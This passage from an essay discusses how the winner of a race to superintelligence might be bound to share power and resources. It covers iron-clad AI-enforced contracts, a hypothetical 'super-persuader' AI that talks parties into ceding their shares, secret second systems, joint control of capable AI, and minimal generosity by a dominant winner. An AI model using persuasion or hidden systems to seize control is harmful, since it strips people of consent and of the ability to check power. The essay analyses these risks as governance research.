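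The chance to reach an agreement disappears as a leader emerges. In the example, a party that thinks it has more than about a 68 percent chance of winning would rather gamble than guarantee the others 1 percent each. Anything that reveals who is ahead, such as a published test score, can therefore remove the leader's reason to sign.

Forethought gives another reason to agree early. People who are not yet rich mostly want things that modest resources can provide, so a bargain now could give them most of what they want. Once they have those things, they may want ever more resources and be much harder to satisfy. But an early agreement could fix a small, growing movement's share at a level that reflects its present weakness, which is why Tomasik would not settle early on poor terms.

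This kind of insurance also covers only those who take part in it. John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" is a thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. People facing real uncertainty about AI know much more about their position. A farmer in Malawi knows that he won't win the race to build superintelligence, and the companies that might win know this too. Ten competing companies could insure one another and still leave him with nothing.

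### What could bind the winner

After the contest, the winner in the ten-party example can keep the whole prize, worth 1, or honour the agreement and keep a share worth about 0.95. Nobody can punish it for breaking the agreement. This is an extreme case of the commitment problem, because the winner will never again need the others' cooperation.

Forethought thinks superintelligence could solve this by enabling "iron-clad contracts" between parties that don't trust each other. For example, the parties might build an AI system that carries out the agreed division and that none of them can later alter. Superintelligent advisers could also find bargains that human negotiators would miss.

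However, the system has to exist, and everyone has to trust it, before any party has overwhelming power. If only the winner can build it, the winner decides whether to build it and what it does. The others would need to know that the leader had no second, secret system, which is the same difficulty Patell and Guest found with AI systems that refuse to help anyone trample others. Without some protection, a powerful enough winner might also destroy the system.

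Even a contract that nobody can break may still let the parties change it by consent. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. A winner with such a system could persuade the others to sign away their shares. They suggest treating consent as valid only if the person has a qualified AI adviser, but this would protect the others only if the winner left them with an adviser good enough to resist the super-persuader.

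Unbreakable contracts could also enforce bad commitments. They would make Alice's threat to mistreat animals much more credible, and nobody could call it off if Bob refused to pay. A mistaken agreement would be equally hard to undo.

Gauthier offers a different solution, in which people become disposed to keep agreements even when they could gain by cheating. He argues that this is rational because others can partly see a person's disposition and will leave likely cheats out of their bargains. This would bind the winner only if the others could tell before the contest how it would behave afterwards. Human leaders are hard to read, and they can change or die. AI systems might eventually be easier to inspect, but developers can't yet inspect them reliably.

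Preventing anyone from gaining overwhelming power may be easier than binding whoever has it. The parties could build the most capable systems jointly and require several parties to approve any important use. Each would keep some power to stop the others from breaking the agreement, as the rival groups do in Roessler and Ohls's account of power sharing. The arrangement could still fail if one partner tried to take control of the project.

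### When giving costs almost nothing

Even a selfish winner may have reason to include others if it doubts that its power is overwhelming. Suppose it thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a party left with nothing could do damage worth 30 percent of the total. Its expected loss is 1.5 percent, so it would do better to give up 1 percent if that made the party peaceful. This reason for inclusion weakens as the winner becomes more certain of its power.

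If the future is rich enough, however, even a slightly generous winner could choose to share. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5 percent of world output could give everyone $40,000 a year once the world economy was 50 to 75 times its 2017 size. An extremely rich state might be able to give everyone on Earth an excellent life for 0.1 percent of its income. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity *epsilon-magnanimity*, after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

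When a tiny share is enough to give everyone an excellent life, whether the winner gives anything matters more than how much it gives. Suppose one possible winner is equally likely to give away 10 percent or nothing, and another is certain to give away 0.1 percent. The first gives 50 times as much on average, but if 0.1 percent is enough, the second is the safer choice because the first has a 50 percent chance of leaving everyone with nothing.

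Forethought similarly thinks we should aim to give easily satisfied moral views, such as the one that needs only the Milky Way, the tiny fraction of resources they require. Satisfying some views might take even fewer resources than it seems to, because the same resources can serve two views at once. If one party wants people to be blissful and another wants them to be wise, a society of blissful, wise people might satisfy both.

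Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 percent of what their wealth could earn. It treats this as weak evidence that people won't spend most of their wealth on others as they get richer. Still, 6 percent is far more than epsilon-magnanimity requires. But an average over many billionaires is a poor guide to a single winner, who might be one of those who give almost nothing. A ruthless contest for total power may also favor that kind of winner.

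A winner with vast resources can share them with little sacrifice, but this doesn't help everyone. Bostrom and colleagues apply the idea to values that others oppose only because satisfying them uses resources. The parties people most want to exclude are usually ones whose aims they find wrong, and giving the winner more resources doesn't remove that objection. It may still make a harmless share, such as Farmer Joe's shirts, easy to grant. But a winner that wants as much of the universe as possible loses something it values by giving away even 0.1 percent.

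Several reasons for inclusion, such as compensation for risk, don't depend on what the weak can do. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would share the risk of a disaster whether or not she agreed to it, so fairness requires that she also share the benefits if things go well. The same applies to the Malawian farmer whom the companies' insurance would leave out.

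A winner might also include others because it is unsure which values are right. If it thinks there is some chance that another view is correct, it can give that view a small share while giving up little of its own. Forethought adds that when only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them holds the correct view, and if none does, trade among them can't make up for its absence. Finally, a winner might include others out of what Hume called humanity, the ordinary wish not to be cruel to those who can't fight back.

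These reasons can persuade only a winner who cares about fairness, being right or other people. They would not persuade a selfish dictator who was certain of his power, or an AI with no such concerns. This is a strong argument for settling the shares, and who will be able to enforce them, while several parties can still refuse.

Even a generous winner may not give people much security. Hume's creatures would hold their possessions only by our permission, and people living on an income from an unchallenged ruler would be in the same position, because he or his successor could stop paying. Bostrom and colleagues point out that many actors with different values could also provide a minimum for everyone, if each kept some influence over the future. People could then turn to the others if one actor stopped providing for them.
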